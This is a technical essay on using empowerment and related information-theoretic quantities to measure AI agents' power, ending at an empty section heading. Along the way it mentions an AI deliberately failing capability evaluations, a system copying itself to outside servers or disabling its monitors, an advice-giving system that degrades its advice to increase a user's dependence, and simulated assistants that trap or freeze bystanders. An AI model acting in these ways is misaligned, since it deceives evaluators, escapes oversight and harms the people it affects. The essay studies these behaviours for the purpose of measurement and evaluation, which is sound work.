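The proof of the upper limit on revelation assumes that others' behaviour depends on the agent's goal only through what the agent has done. This is reasonable when the agent is a person and the other party is a robot that doesn't know what the person wants. It is less plausible when the agent is an AI system, because people usually know what they have asked it to do. Suppose an operator tells a system to get one of four doors open and then opens it herself, while the system's actions have no effect. The trajectory reveals the goal completely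 and the goal is always attained, so revelation and the floor are both 2 bits, but directed information and empowerment are zero. The assumption is more plausible for a goal that the system has concealed, since nobody else can act on it.

Where the assumption holds, low empowerment limits how many different outcomes an AI system can reliably bring about. If it has 1 bit of closed-loop empowerment and 16 mutually exclusive goals, its average success rate can't exceed about 49%. A system reaches this limit if it gets the outcome it aims for 49% of the time and otherwise gets one of the other fifteen at random.

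The limit applies to the average over many goals, so it provides little protection against one bad outcome. One bit of empowerment is enough for a system to choose whether to carry out a single harmful plan. For systems with wide access, the limit may also be too high to matter, since 9 bits is enough to attain any of 512 goals with certainty.

Capability may be easier to measure in AI systems than in people. Evaluators can tell an AI system to pursue each goal in turn and count its successes, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot has to rely on a model of how a person would pursue goals she may not have. But the AI system might fail on purpose, which would make it look less capable than it is.

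### The case for a measure without goals

Every advantage of individual power over empowerment depends on the list of goals, and whoever writes the list can get it wrong. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment partly because designers would otherwise have to design and adjust a utility function for each new case. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list is open to error and manipulation, because it may include many more variations of some goals than of others. If a designer lists eight kinds of tea as separate goals but lists leaving the building only once, a working kettle alone is worth 3 bits and an unlocked front door alone is worth none.

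They suggest making every possible state a goal, which removes the designer's choice but also the protection against irrelevant control. In the toggle example, if every final state is a goal, individual power is 6 bits for the board and 2.32 bits for the doors, the same as final-state empowerment.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that an assistant can hinder a person when its list of her possible goals omits the true one. In the simulation, a person stood in the centre of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant tried to infer her goal from two candidates that included the right one, she always reached it. When the right one was missing, she reached it in only 55% of trials, because the assistant sometimes put a block on her goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence.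 With an assistant that increased her empowerment instead, she always reached her goal, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when inference worked.

This result counts against betting on a single goal more than against individual power, which gives weight to every goal on the list. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a robot maximised an early version of individual power in a small gridworld where every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the person's way. However, listing every possible goal is easy in a gridworld but much harder in an office or a country.

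Under certain conditions, empowerment can also serve people's goals without a list of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove that a person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of her effective empowerment, which they compute from her current actions and the states that follow. The theorem requires a long horizon, that every state be reachable, and that her possible rewards be spread evenly over all states. The even spread is an assumption about goals, and it is false for someone who cares about four rooms and not about toggles. They also warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. Having a child leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but an assistant should not discourage it. Individual power has the same problem if the holidays are on the list.

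Goal-free methods have had some practical success. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The assistant didn't have to infer anyone's goal, but it was trained on code that people had written for their own purposes, which probably kept its suggestions relevant.

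The list used to measure an AI system's own power could consist of outcomes that people want to prevent, such as the system copying itself to outside servers or disabling its monitors. Individual power would then measure how many of these the system could bring about if it tried, without requiring a guess about what it wants. Empowerment to the full state would also include harms that nobody has thought of, which such a list leaves out, but it would include a great deal that doesn't matter as well.

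## One agent's gain and another's loss

People who worry about power-seeking AI mostly fear that it will take control away from humans. Political theorists distinguish power to bring things about from power over other people. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that these are two aspects of one concept, because power to do things also consists of social relations. Empowerment has no such social element, so the robot has plenty of power to move around even though it is alone on its nine cells.

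Suppose a woman and a robot share a house, and each has a switch that reliably controls one lamp. The outcome is the state of all the lamps after each of them has had one chance to press. Several changes to the house could alter their empowerment:

| | Robot | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Robot gets a switch for a spare lamp | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Robot gets sole control of the woman's lamp | 2 bits | 0 bits |
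| Robot cuts the wire to the woman's lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The robot gains as much from the spare lamp as from hers, so if it cares only about its own empowerment, it has no reason to prefer either. In the last row, she loses everything even though the robot gains nothing.

### How another agent's policy enters the channel

Now suppose they share a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, and pressing either switch changes the lamp. The woman's influence then depends on what the robot does. To calculate it, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the robot's actions:

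p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over every action b of the robot

Here a is the woman's action and π is the robot's policy, which is now part of her environment. If the robot presses with probability q, her switch in effect does the opposite of what it should with probability q, so her empowerment is 1 − h(q). That is 1 bit if the robot never presses, 0.53 bits if it presses one time in ten, and 0 if it presses half the time.

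The robot's empowerment depends on her policy, not its own. If she leaves her switch alone, the robot has 1 bit in all three cases. Her empowerment can therefore fall from 1 bit to 0 while the robot's stays the same, and someone who monitored only the robot's score would miss the drop.

In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv treat two agents as senders that share a channel. In one example, the agents stand in a corridor and cannot occupy the same cell. If each can move left, move right or stay, their combined influence is 3.17 bits when two empty cells separate them and 2.5 bits when they stand side by side. If they can only move left or right, it is 2 bits at either distance, even though they still collide. Collisions don't reduce their combined influence in this case because each agent's choice still affects where the two end up.

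Agents can also gain by acting together. Another example channel works like a committee of two in which a coin toss settles any disagreement. The members have 0.5 bits of empowerment between them if they vote independently and 1 bit if they coordinate. Measuring AI agents one at a time could therefore understate what they can do as a group.

### When agents respond to each other

Fixed action sequences are a poor way to measure influence in a shared world because they leave out who can react to whom. Suppose the woman decides at random whether to press the staircase switch, and the robot then looks at the lamp and turns it off if it is on. The robot decides the outcome every time, and her empowerment is 0. The robot's policy-choice empowerment is 1 bit, but its open-loop empowerment is 0 because no press chosen in advance makes the lamp more likely to be off. Measured by open-loop empowerment,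 nobody in the house would have any influence over the lamp.

Tiomkin and colleagues likewise warn that open-loop empowerment can underestimate an agent's influence when its surroundings respond to it, as an opponent or a helper would. They tested only a simplified case, the racetrack, and left worlds with several full agents for later work. Even a closed-loop measure needs a model of how the others will respond. If a guard opens doors on request but would stop after the first theft, a model that omits this change will overestimate the empowerment of a robot that steals.

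### Dominance without a motive

Salge and colleagues note that when agents in a shared world each maximise their own empowerment, the result depends heavily on the situation, and sometimes every agent ends up with high empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* shows how the agents' strength can affect the result. Two agents each turn the hinge of their own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. Each agent counts only its influence over its own pendulum's angle and treats the other's actions as noise. The calculation adjusts each agent's probing actions in turn until neither agent could increase its empowerment by changing its own.

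When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The stronger agent's objective didn't include the weaker one, and it gained power over the other agent as a by-product of seeking influence over its own body.

Helping one agent can also leave others worse off. In a simulated flock of 100, 99 agents acted to raise the empowerment of the other one, the leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock. The others lined up with each other and gave up their freedom of direction.

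### Assistants and bystanders

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in small simulated worlds. Each was a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither assistant's objective included the bystander.

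The measure is a simple form of effective empowerment. A person picks her next move at random, everybody moves at random for two more steps, and the score is how much knowing that first move helps predict where she ends up. Her total is the sum of these scores over an episode, with later ones counting for less. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

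They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

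In the layouts with the largest losses, the assistants obstructed the bystander in different ways. Some that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others built a narrow gap and blocked it. One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it never helped the user. Assistants with the power to freeze used it when the bystander moved near the user.

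The figures of 27% to 56% are hard to interpret. The paper counts any fall, however small, as disempowerment, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50%. The figures also depend on the baseline, which is a random assistant. Because a random assistant sometimes moves the box that traps the bystander, leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment. It wouldn't count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. The comparison between 27% and 96% is stronger evidence because the two assistants had the same abilities and worked in the same layouts. It shows that the harm depends on the assistant's objective and not just on its surroundings.

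Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant's training score assumed that the bystander would move at random, which gave that assistant less reason to interfere. But the same assumption weakens the measurement, because the estimate makes the assistant move at random too. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has put the boxes, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

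As a remedy, they tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, an idea from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020). They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

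### Four conditions for a measure of power

An AI system can gain power over a person without acting directly on her surroundings. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a system that only gives advice. A person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what she would have done without it. The system's messages can raise ε, as when somebody stops checking an assistant's driving directions because they are usually right.

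Oberman requires a measure of power in this setting to meet four conditions. Oberman gives the verdicts on the first, second and fourth, but not the exceptions for process empowerment, which follow from the example of the persisting coin.

| Condition | Does empowerment meet it? |
|---|---|
| It needs no probability distribution over reward functions | Yes |
| It measures steering and not luck | Yes, except process empowerment and its variant |
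| It is zero if the advice has no effect, and equals a direct agent's power if the person always complies | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| Subtracting it gives the person's loss, meaning how much less she can attain | No |

Oberman does not say whether empowerment meets the third condition, but an example with eight doors suggests that it does. Suppose the system recommends a door, and the person goes through it with probability ε and otherwise stays at home. This is equivalent to the earlier corridor of unreliable doors, so the system's empowerment is 3ε bits. That is 0 if she always ignores the recommendation and 3 bits if she always follows it, the same as if the system could go through the doors itself.

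Between these extremes, low empowerment can accompany a large loss. In Oberman's simplest example, a person left to herself always does a hard task that she values, and the system can recommend an easy task that she doesn't value. If she follows the advice half the time, the system can halve the average value she gets per round, but its empowerment is only 0.32 bits.

Empowerment fails the fourth condition because a change in bits doesn't measure what the person can still attain, judged by her own values. The board of seven toggles is an extreme case, because it gave the woman more empowerment than the doors did but kept her out of every room.

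Meeting this condition requires somebody to specify what the person values. Oberman uses one measure for the third condition and another for the fourth. The system's power is how far it could move events from the course they would take without it. The person's power is how much value she could secure regardless of what the system told her. Empowerment's failure on the fourth condition therefore doesn't rule it out as a measure of the system's power.

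In the simplest example, the system's gain is exactly the user's loss, because the system can divert a fraction ε of her actions and she can guarantee only 1 − ε. The system earns approval, which rises with her reliance, so it may earn more approval by giving slightly less useful advice that makes her more dependent. For one set of parameter values, the best strategy never gives such advice in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, although the system's reward is the same in both cases.

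The idea of a guarantee comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The woman's guaranteed empowerment is the lowest value her empowerment could have under any policy of the robot. Suppose the robot has sole control of her lamp but always sets it as she asks. Her empowerment in practice is still 1 bit, since her requests determine the outcome, but her guaranteed empowerment is 0. With the spare lamp, both are 1 bit. Guaranteed empowerment measures how exposed she is to the robot, and it would be just as low if the robot had never sought control of her lamp.

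### Measuring the search for power over people

Transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to what another agent senses, is one candidate measure of power over people. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses it alongside ordinary empowerment to design computer game characters that raise their own empowerment while raising or lowering another's. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* uses a different version, in which the channel ends at the other agent's next action. This makes it close to that agent's plasticity.

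Empowerment, with or without feedback, doesn't measure how much another agent loses. A robot that can switch each of ten lamps in a woman's view on or off has 10 bits of influence over what she senses, but the lamps don't restrict her. A robot that can only bolt her door or leave it open has 1 bit, yet bolting the door could cut her empowerment from 3 bits to 0. If we instead measure the robot's influence over her actions, a truthful warning can score as high as a threat.

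It seems better to calculate people's empowerment separately and compare it with what they would have had under a baseline policy, as the seeking score does for the robot. The two results should stay separate, because adding them can hide a takeover. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose guiding a robot by several kinds of empowerment at once. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself, the human's gives it a reason to protect her, and the influence of her actions on the robot makes it responsive to her. The robot's behaviour depends on how it weighs these three. In the house with two lamps, the unweighted sum of the robot's and the woman's empowerment is 2 bits whether or not the robot takes over her lamp. If her switch fails one time in ten and the robot's never does, the takeover raises the sum from 1.53 bits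 to 2.

With many people, an average could hide one person's complete loss. Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine people's individual power I in a way that penalises inequality:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over everyone

With ξ set to 1, two people with 2 bits of power each have a combined score of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the score falls to about −0.09. The same formula would work with empowerment in place of individual power.

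None of these figures would change if only people's wants changed. If an AI system persuaded a woman never to leave her house, her empowerment would stay the same because she could still walk out of the door. The sociologist Steven Lukes counted shaping people's wants as a form of power in its own right, and Oberman leaves it to future work.

Identifying the robot's motive again requires an experiment. Suppose the robot can take over either the woman's lamp or an identical spare beside it, with equal effort. A robot that only wants more control, or more light, has no reason to prefer hers. If it keeps choosing hers even after someone swaps the two lamps, it is probably seeking power over her in particular.

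But a robot can be dangerous without that preference, as the stronger pendulum showed. A robot indifferent to her loss will take her lamp as soon as that is slightly easier than taking the spare. Evaluators could therefore make the spare gradually harder to reach and record how much extra effort the robot will accept before it takes hers.

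## What agents trained to maximise empowerment do

Researchers can train an agent with empowerment as its only reward and see what it does. The agent's motive is then known, whereas in the experiment with the two lamps the evaluator has to infer the robot's motive from its behaviour. If empowerment measures power, an agent trained this way should gather resources, stay alive and reshape its surroundings. For a long time nobody could test this in a world with many resources, because exact methods have to evaluate every action sequence or policy in every state.

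### The variational lower bound

Most training methods avoid the exact calculation by using a guesser, as Gregor and colleagues did for their options. If the agent makes choice z (a sequence of actions or a whole policy) with probability p(z), and the guesser gives that choice a probability q(z | s) after seeing the final state s, then

I(Z; S) ≥ average of log₂ [q(z | s) / p(z)]

The average is over the agent's choices and the states they lead to. If the guesser used the true probability p(z | s) of each choice given the final state, the right-hand side would equal the mutual information. For any other guesser, it is smaller by the average of log₂ [p(z | s) / q(z | s)]. This difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is never negative.

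For example, suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, each always leading to a different room. The mutual information between skill and room is 2 bits, but the estimate depends on the guesser.

| Probability the guesser gives to the correct skill | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1/4 (no idea) | 0 bits |
| 1/100 (confidently wrong) | −4.64 bits |

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied this bound, which Barber and Agakov had derived earlier, to empowerment. The bound is convenient mainly because the agent only has to try actions and record where it ends up, without needing the transition probabilities.

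The estimate can rank states wrongly if the agent hasn't found its best choices. An agent that knows eight reliable skills in a state with 3 bits of empowerment, but only two in a state with 10 bits, will prefer the first state. The estimate can also be too high if the guesser has memorised its training data, because the guarantee against overestimation applies only to the true average.

### Why the early methods stayed small

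Mohamed and Rezende trained agents on images of gridworlds, using a lower bound on empowerment. In worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also compute empowerment exactly, the bound peaked in the same places as the exact values. In worlds with moving parts, one agent built a wall to keep out lava that was filling its maze, another headed first for a key and then for the door it opened, and a third learned to escape a predator. These are small-scale versions of the expected behaviours, but the agents looked only five steps ahead, and the measure assumed action sequences fixed in advance.

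A year later, Gregor and colleagues used options to bring in feedback. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) extended the bound to continuous control, using a model of the system's motion learned from raw data.

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) argues that such bounds are often biased, unstable in training and require a lot of data. This is partly because the guesser, the source of probing actions and the controller that moves to empowered states all have to learn at once. Zhao and colleagues instead learned a compressed description of the world in which outcomes are a linear function of actions plus Gaussian noise, because the capacity of that kind of channel is easy to compute. They tested the method mainly on balancing pendulums and similar systems. It needs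 experience of many different action sequences in the most empowered states, which gets harder to collect as the number of dimensions grows.

Balancing is a weak test of whether a measure captures power. In a recent example, Chung and colleagues dropped the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on the ground and gave it no goal except empowerment. It got up, settled into a crouch and stayed there, because it had more control crouching than standing straight. The standard empowerment controller never stabilised. So an agent that maximises empowerment may just steady itself if its world contains nothing worth collecting.

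### One policy to get into position, another to act

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues aim to handle larger worlds by building on existing skill-learning methods. They use policy-choice empowerment, so the skills can react to what happens. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment, trains a positioning policy and a skill policy together.

1. The positioning policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode.
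2. The agent draws a skill at random and follows it from wherever it has got to, for 300 steps in the robot simulations and up to 900 in the game described below.
3. A classifier, which plays the part of the guesser, learns to identify the skill from the state at the switch and the state at some random later time.
4. The skill policy earns more reward when the classifier can identify the skill, so different skills learn to have different effects.
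5. To estimate a state's potential empowerment, the algorithm averages the reward it predicts for eight random skills that start there.
6. The positioning policy earns this estimate as its reward in every state it visits, so it learns to go where many skills work.

The skills are points on a sphere with 2 to 16 dimensions, so there are infinitely many. The finished reward compares the skill the agent used with 1,023 random ones, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

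### Eight achievements in a survival game

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent sees only part of the world and has 17 actions. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, but Ji and colleagues gave no reward for them. They ran training five times with different random seeds and tested each run in 128 new worlds. After a billion steps, the agents reached 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The estimate of empowerment rose over the same period.

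The best earlier method without external rewards, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), reached about 5.5. It rewards an agent for actions after which its future is hard to predict. This is close to the opposite of rewarding control, yet it also leads agents to collect things and make tools. A high achievement count is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing empowerment.

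The comparison between 7–8 and 5.5 is also not entirely even, because the two methods use different learning algorithms. The billion steps also exclude the classifier's extra practice, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step counted. The achievement count covers both phases of an episode, so it includes what the skills achieved in up to 900 steps as well as what the positioning policy achieved in its 100.

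A more serious complication is that after one billion training steps, the reward was not yet a valid bound on empowerment. The bound includes a correction that turns the classifier's raw scores into proper probabilities. Because this correction discourages exploration, Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 30% of the two billion training steps and phased it in over the next 50%. At one billion steps, it had only 40% of its full weight.

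Agents trained without the correction reached more than nine achievements, but the score no longer estimated empowerment. Agents trained with the correction from the start learned far fewer. An agent can't value skills it has never discovered, so the achievement count partly measures how well the method explores, and a low count doesn't mean that a truly empowered agent would achieve little.

### The choice of what to count

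In the game, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's influence over its inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over those would include skills for making itself ill. The choice is sensible, but it partly determines the result. Of the achievements listed in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023), twelve are for obtaining a material or a tool, which is what the twelve inventory variables record. Another four are for placing something the agent has collected or made from its materials. An agent that learns to vary its inventory will therefore gather resources and score well, whether or not resources would affect a measure that counted influence over everything.

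The estimate also depends on the horizon. The random delay in step 3 averages about 20 game steps, so the estimate mostly reflects how the agent can change its inventory in the near future.

The robot experiments show the effect of the choice more directly. In Ant and AntSoccer, a four-legged robot shares a closed arena with a ball. In BuilderBench, a gripper can reach three blocks in a corner.

| | Ant | AntSoccer | BuilderBench |
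|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | All 42 variables, including joint angles | The ball's position | The blocks' positions |
| Positioning policy | Goes to the middle of the arena | Goes to the ball | Gets behind the blocks and stays there |
| Skills | Spread out across the arena | Kick the ball in different directions | Knock the blocks in different directions |
| Mohamed and Rezende's method | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Disturbs the blocks but doesn't stay close |
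| Zhao and colleagues' method | Hardly moves | Doesn't reliably approach the ball | Disturbs the blocks but doesn't stay close |

Ant and AntSoccer use the same robot and arena, but the robot moves towards the ball only when empowerment is measured over the ball. An instruction to maximise empowerment is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the variables.

Ji and colleagues measured the behaviour of the positioning policies in the table by recording each robot's distance from its target at the switch, averaged over 128 test environments. They used five seeds for their own method and for Zhao and colleagues', and three for Mohamed and Rezende's. They rebuilt both older methods because neither had complete public code, and they didn't report running them in the game. Both older methods measure open-loop empowerment, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of feedback from the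 benefit of more stable training.

### High scores for twitching

If every distinguishable state counts, control over small details can add more to empowerment than control over location. The arena contains 576 tiles of one square metre, so an agent that could reach any tile at will would have log₂ 576 ≈ 9.2 bits of influence over its location. An agent that stood still and could set one joint to any of 1,024 distinguishable angles would have 10 bits. In the robot simulations, Ji and colleagues add noise to the states that the classifier sees, so that skills must have larger effects to be identifiable. Adding noise was also the earlier remedy for infinite empowerment in continuous worlds.

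Noise alone was not enough, so the method also restricted the classifier to a simple form that compares a learned summary of the later state with a summary of the state at the switch. With a more flexible classifier, estimated empowerment in Ant was higher but the behaviour was worse. In AntSoccer, the skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 tiles during training instead of 539. In Ant, a classifier trained only on skills that started from copied switch states also picked up tiny perturbations, and the robot hardly moved.

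The same type of classifier gave the best results in the game. The alternative produced many achievements there even though its empowerment estimate collapsed. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the size of estimates across versions, because the versions optimise different things. But an estimate that can rise as behaviour gets worse, or collapse while achievements stay high, is a poor measure of how powerful an agent has become.

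In a test of the switch between policies, the two policies were trained separately from the same starting point. The skills still worked there, but the positioning policy ended up far from the blocks and the middle of the arena. In the game, it collected few achievements. An agent apparently has to practise its skills in the places it is learning to seek out.

### Houses and zombies

The paper's most striking behaviour comes from selected episodes. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house against enemies that appear at night. Other episodes show agents making tools at a crafting table and killing or dodging zombies and skeletons. These examples all come from a single run, although selected episodes from the other four runs also show agents altering the landscape.

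These episodes show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often or why. Placing a table or a plant uses up materials and so changes the inventory. A skill policy rewarded for distinctive inventories can therefore be rewarded for placing things even if they provide no shelter. Removing the enemies would test this, because protection would be a poor explanation if the agent still built its walls.

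Survival also has a simple explanation. A dead agent has no influence and gets no reward, so almost any reward that is positive at every step will teach an agent to stay alive. Ji and colleagues trained another agent only to survive. It learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated, so the empowerment reward contributes something beyond survival.

### Central places and doorways

Ji and colleagues' companion paper, *The Geometry of Empowerment*, explains why these agents move towards central states. Each policy that an agent could follow from a state gives a probability distribution over where it will be at a random later time. Ji and colleagues prove that the state's potential empowerment equals the largest divergence of any of these distributions from a single reference distribution, when that reference is chosen to make the largest divergence as small as possible.

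For example, if an agent can go straight to any of four rooms and stay there, the best reference gives each room a probability of 1/4. A policy that always leads to one room diverges from the reference by log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. Potential empowerment is therefore the radius of the set of futures an agent can bring about. The centre of that set is a probability distribution, not a place on the map. In one gridworld, a key gives access to extra areas, and the agent fetches it before going to the middle of the room. Standing in the same spot without the key would give the agent a smaller radius.

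They also prove that empowerment measures how much time an agent saves by committing to a skill. Suppose it has one reliable skill for each of eight rooms. If it picks skills at random, it needs eight attempts on average to reach a given room, but with the right skill it needs one. The saving is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3 bits. Doorways therefore score highly, since an agent in one can get quickly to either side by committing to a direction. When they put a wall with a narrow opening across a gridworld and used a long horizon, the most empowered cells were at the opening. A doorway is also a good place from which to block other people, although the formula has no term for them.

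Central states can help an agent with tasks it doesn't yet know about. If a world has finitely many states and rewards are drawn at random without favouring any state, an agent that learns the reward and then picks its best skill gets an average reward of at least a fixed multiple of the mutual information between its skills and the outcome. This is only a lower bound, so a state with higher mutual information doesn't always give a higher average reward. For example, two outcomes that the agent can reach reliably can give more mutual information than three that it reaches less reliably, even if the three would bring more reward on average.

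There is no floor in continuous worlds with smooth rewards, because an agent can have an unlimited number of distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same place. Its empowerment is then unbounded, but its choice of skill hardly affects its reward. The twitching robot is a practical example of this theorem. The floor can also be missing in finite worlds if rewards depend on things the agent doesn't control.

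### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

The agents discussed so far have empowerment as their reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the much broader claim that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment. If so, power-seeking would be a direct consequence of the agent's design and not only a means to reward.

Their ideal agent is AIXI, a theoretical construction by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power. A later version, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan, and under suitable assumptions it eventually does as well as AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi derive an equation that amounts to

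variational empowerment = empowerment − average divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own actions

As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The divergence corresponds to the shortfall in the variational bound, and removing a shortfall makes an estimate accurate without raising the quantity being estimated. In the example with four rooms, a better guesser raises the estimate from 0 bits to 2, but the agent's influence is 2 bits throughout. Or suppose the nine-cell robot earns reward only for sitting on its off switch. Once it has learned to go there and to predict that it will, the divergence and the robot's empowerment are both zero.

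The derivation also has a problem. The guesser in the bound infers past actions from their outcome, while Self-AIXI predicts its next action from what has already happened. Hayashi and Takahashi treat these two probabilities as the same, but they can differ because an outcome can reveal an action that nobody could have predicted.

They illustrate the claim with an agent that chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that seeks empowerment will prefer the first region, but this doesn't show that AIXI seeks empowerment, which the argument was supposed to establish. AIXI might still seek power as a means to reward, as the theorems on POWER suggest for many goals, but this argument gives no separate reason to expect it.

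### The inference that fails

Even conclusive evidence that agents trained to maximise empowerment amass resources would not show that agents trained for other goals seek empowerment. Some agents may seek it because their designers included it in the objective. Chung and colleagues, for instance, add empowerment to a robot's task objective and find that the combination succeeds at least as often as either part alone. Claims that other agents seek empowerment need separate evidence.

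Behaviour in survival games can't establish that an agent was trained to maximise empowerment, because very different rewards lead to the same early steps. *Craftax* (2024) tested agents on a larger version of the game Crafter, with achievements as the reward. The agents quickly learned most of the basic achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and adding exploration bonuses didn't help. An observer who sees an agent make a pickaxe can't tell whether it was rewarded for achievements, unpredictability or empowerment, and the agent's influence over its inventory grows in all three cases.

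An experimenter could distinguish the motives with a task in which gaining power is no longer useful. For example, they could train agents to reach a room that they can enter only with an empty inventory. An agent that values only reaching the room should drop everything at the door, while one that also values control over its inventory should tend to keep its items.

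## Measuring empowerment in trained agents

Developers train most language-model agents to do what users ask, not to maximise empowerment, so an evaluator must estimate their influence from their behaviour. *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a research plan from the AI safety training programme MATS, proposed using empowerment to measure these agents' power and then studying power-seeking behaviour. The resulting paper, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), instead presents empowerment as a proxy for general competence that doesn't require a list of goals.

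### From a log to a number in bits

Their method, EELMA, needs only a record of what the agent saw and did.

1. Run the agent on many tasks and save the text of every observation and action.
2. Pair each observation and action with an observation from a random later point in the same run.
3. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A pretrained language model does most of this, and a small trainable network shortens the list to 32 numbers.
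4. Train one classifier to pick out the true later observation from a batch that includes later observations from other runs, given only the current observation. Train a second to do the same given the current action as well.
5. Subtract the first classifier's score for the true later observation from the second's, and average over all steps.

The average is positive if knowing the action makes the future easier to recognise. EELMA uses embeddings because the same state may be described to an agent as "the agent is at (1, 2)" or "located at x=1, y=2", and a method that counts transitions treats these as different states. When Song and colleagues paraphrased the observations in a small gridworld, the counting method was off by about 0.30 bits per state and EELMA by 0.05.

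The quantity that EELMA tries to estimate is

effective empowerment = average of I(Aₜ; S₊ | sₜ) over the states that the agent visits

where Aₜ is a single action and S₊ is the state at a random later time. The formula has no maximum, and the actions come from the agent's own policy, so this is effective and not potential empowerment.

This measure allows for feedback in a limited way. The agent chooses each action after seeing the current state and keeps reacting afterwards. Because the formula holds the current state fixed, an action that copies what the agent has just seen adds nothing to the score, so the robot with the dead button correctly scores zero. But the formula takes one action at a time as input rather than a whole policy, so a plan with many steps counts only through what each step adds to a prediction of the future.

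The agent's task can also make an action look influential when it isn't. Suppose an agent has to go left on half its tasks and right on the other half, and it starts by writing "left" or "right" in a notepad that it never reads. The note perfectly predicts where the agent goes but doesn't affect it, so the formula gives the note 1 bit and the measure fails the null test. Song and colleagues deliberately keep the task out of the estimator's input. Adding the task would remove this error, but then an agent that pursues each task in a fixed way would score zero, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' result about known goals.

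### Boxes and disks

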